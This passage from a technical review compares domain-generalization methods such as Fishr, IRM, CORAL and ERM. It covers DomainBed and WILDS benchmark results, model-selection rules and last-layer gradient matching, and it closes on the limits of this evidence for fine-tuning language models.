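### Fishr and the other gradient methods

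Ramé and colleagues ran Fishr on DomainBed and collected the scores of other methods. They emphasize the results with test-environment validation, where Fishr had the highest average of 18 methods, at 70.8% against 68.7% for ERM. Colored MNIST accounts for three quarters of this difference. The next table shows Colored MNIST separately from the average over the five real datasets, calculated from their listed scores.

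| Method | Colored MNIST, test-environment validation | Real datasets, test-environment validation | Colored MNIST, training-environment validation | Real datasets, training-environment validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8 | 65.0 | 51.5 | 63.3 |
| IRM | 67.7 | 60.6 | 52.0 | 61.6 |
| V-REx | 67.0 | 62.5 | 51.8 | 61.9 |
| AND-mask | 58.6 | 63.3 | 51.3 | 62.0 |
| SAND-mask | 62.3 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
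| Fish | 61.8 | 64.8 | 51.6 | 63.9 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 65.7 | 52.0 | 64.0 |
| CORAL | 58.6 | 65.6 | 51.5 | 64.6 |

On the real datasets, Fishr is 0.7 points better than ERM under either rule. The improvement is largest on OfficeHome, where Fishr reaches 68.2% ± 0.2 against ERM's 66.4% ± 0.5 with test-environment validation, and 67.8% ± 0.1 against 66.5% ± 0.3 with training-environment validation. On DomainNet, it gains 0.5 and 0.8 points respectively. The gains on both datasets are larger than the standard errors. On PACS, the two methods differ by at most 0.2 points.

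Fishr therefore probably has a small advantage on some image datasets, though the standard errors come from only three repetitions. CORAL does about as well as Fishr with test-environment validation and better with training-environment validation. This fits poorly with the theory, because CORAL matches feature distributions without using the labels, which can do harm when label proportions shift. The AND-mask, SAND-mask and V-REx do worse than ERM on the real datasets with both kinds of validation, so comparing environments is not enough by itself to improve on ERM.

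Fishr's success on Colored MNIST depends partly on the moving average of gradient variances it uses to estimate its penalty. Without the moving average, its accuracy in the reversed environment fell from 58.9% ± 3.7 to 34.0% ± 4.5. When Ramé and colleagues gave V-REx a similar moving average of the risks, its overall score on Colored MNIST rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, almost the same as Fishr's. On OfficeHome, the moving average did not help V-REx, which stayed well behind Fishr.

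Researchers also choose the range from which the 20 random settings are drawn. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that this choice can leak information from the test data into results, even under DomainBed's rules. Ramé and colleagues chose Fishr's ranges after some initial experiments. They report that raising the upper limit of the penalty weight tenfold hardly changed the averages. This is some reassurance, but it checks only one of Fishr's three hyperparameters.

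### Whether the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift

IRM should help when the relation between a feature and the label changes between environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that Colored MNIST is the only dataset in DomainBed built this way. In the others, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they are labeled. Ramé and colleagues similarly distinguish *correlation shift*, as in Colored MNIST, from *diversity shift*, as between photographs and drawings of the same objects.

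If that is right, we should expect IRM and ERM to tie. Ahuja and colleagues showed that the two methods approach the same predictor under covariate shift if the environments overlap and the model is flexible enough. The methods nearly tie on VLCS and Terra Incognita with training-environment validation. On DomainNet, IRM scores 7 points lower than ERM, so the penalty hurt performance on that dataset.

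The two kinds of shift are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. The relation between the label and the whole image can stay fixed while the relation between the label and the background changes. This probably happens in Terra Incognita, since different animals may be common at different cameras, and the dataset comes from the same research that motivated the cow example. IRM was 1.5 points ahead of ERM there under one selection rule and 2.5 points behind under the other. IRM could also be defended on the grounds that Terra Incognita's environments overlap little, which Huh and Baidya suspected was the cause of their own poor results.

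These defences may well explain the scores, but they do not help a practitioner choose a method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every algorithm, including ERM, relies on an assumption about the new environment that one cannot test beforehand. A practitioner with data from several hospitals may have good reason to suspect a particular spurious feature, as Zech and colleagues did with the different rates of pneumonia across hospital systems. Without such knowledge, the practitioner has to choose based on typical performance.

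On DomainBed, IRM's typical performance depends on access to labels from the new environment. On Colored MNIST, it gained 10 points over ordinary training with those labels and half a point without them. On the real datasets, it lost 4.4 points with the labels and 1.7 without. Fish and Fishr are safer choices by this measure because they improve slightly on the real datasets with training-environment validation.

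There is also no good theory of when ERM should succeed. An established result in domain adaptation bounds a classifier's error in a new environment by its training error and a distance between the training and new distributions. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) found in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* that this bound does not tightly explain how well networks trained by ERM generalize under distribution shift. Practitioners therefore cannot use it to predict where ERM will fail and a penalty might be worth adding.

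### Pretrained features and the last layer

ERM may do well because pretraining has already supplied most of the features a network needs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, performance in new environments depends mainly on ImageNet accuracy. The gain from the larger ResNet fits this idea, as do ERM's scores on PACS, where it reached 97.2% with photographs as the new environment and 79.3% with sketches. Photographs are not really a new environment for a network pretrained on photographs. For a more accurate evaluation, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends starting from weights trained without labels and testing each model on several new environments.

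If the lower layers are already good, a penalty should correct only the last layer. Ramé and colleagues tested this with their implementation of IGA on OfficeHome. With training-environment validation, accuracy was 57.1% when IGA matched the gradients of all parameters, 66.8% when it matched only those of the last layer, and 66.5% for ERM. With test-environment validation, the scores were 56.9%, 67.2% and 66.4%, respectively.

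This result supports restricting gradient matching to the last layer, at least for pretrained image networks. It does not prove that the pretrained features were sufficient, because the whole network continued to train and the last layer's penalty also affects the features below it. Matching gradients across the whole network may have failed partly because of minibatch noise, which Koyama and Yamaguchi had encountered earlier. A more direct test would freeze the features and compare ways of fitting only the last layer.

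With test-environment validation, matching both the averages and the variances of last-layer gradients worked slightly better than matching either alone. The combination reached 68.3% on OfficeHome, compared with 68.2% for Fishr, which matches only the variances, and 70.7% on Colored MNIST, compared with 68.8%. With training-environment validation, it scored 0.2 points higher than Fishr on OfficeHome but 0.2 points lower on Colored MNIST.

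All the scores in this comparison come from work published between 2020 and 2022, so they mainly show how the methods performed on ResNets and early language models, which are small by current standards. WILDS includes three tests on pretrained language models, all with an ERM baseline. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT to rate Amazon reviews and recognize toxic comments, and CodeGPT, a language model for code, to complete Python programs. IRM scored 1.4 points below ERM on the reviews and 3.6 points below it on the code, and its gain on the comments came from resampling. Shi and colleagues used the related model BERT and found no difference between Fish and their rerun of ERM on the reviews. The reviews and comments are classification tasks with fixed labels, and the code task is scored only on single predicted names, so these tests are weak evidence about fine-tuning current language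 models to write answers or training the reward models that score those answers.
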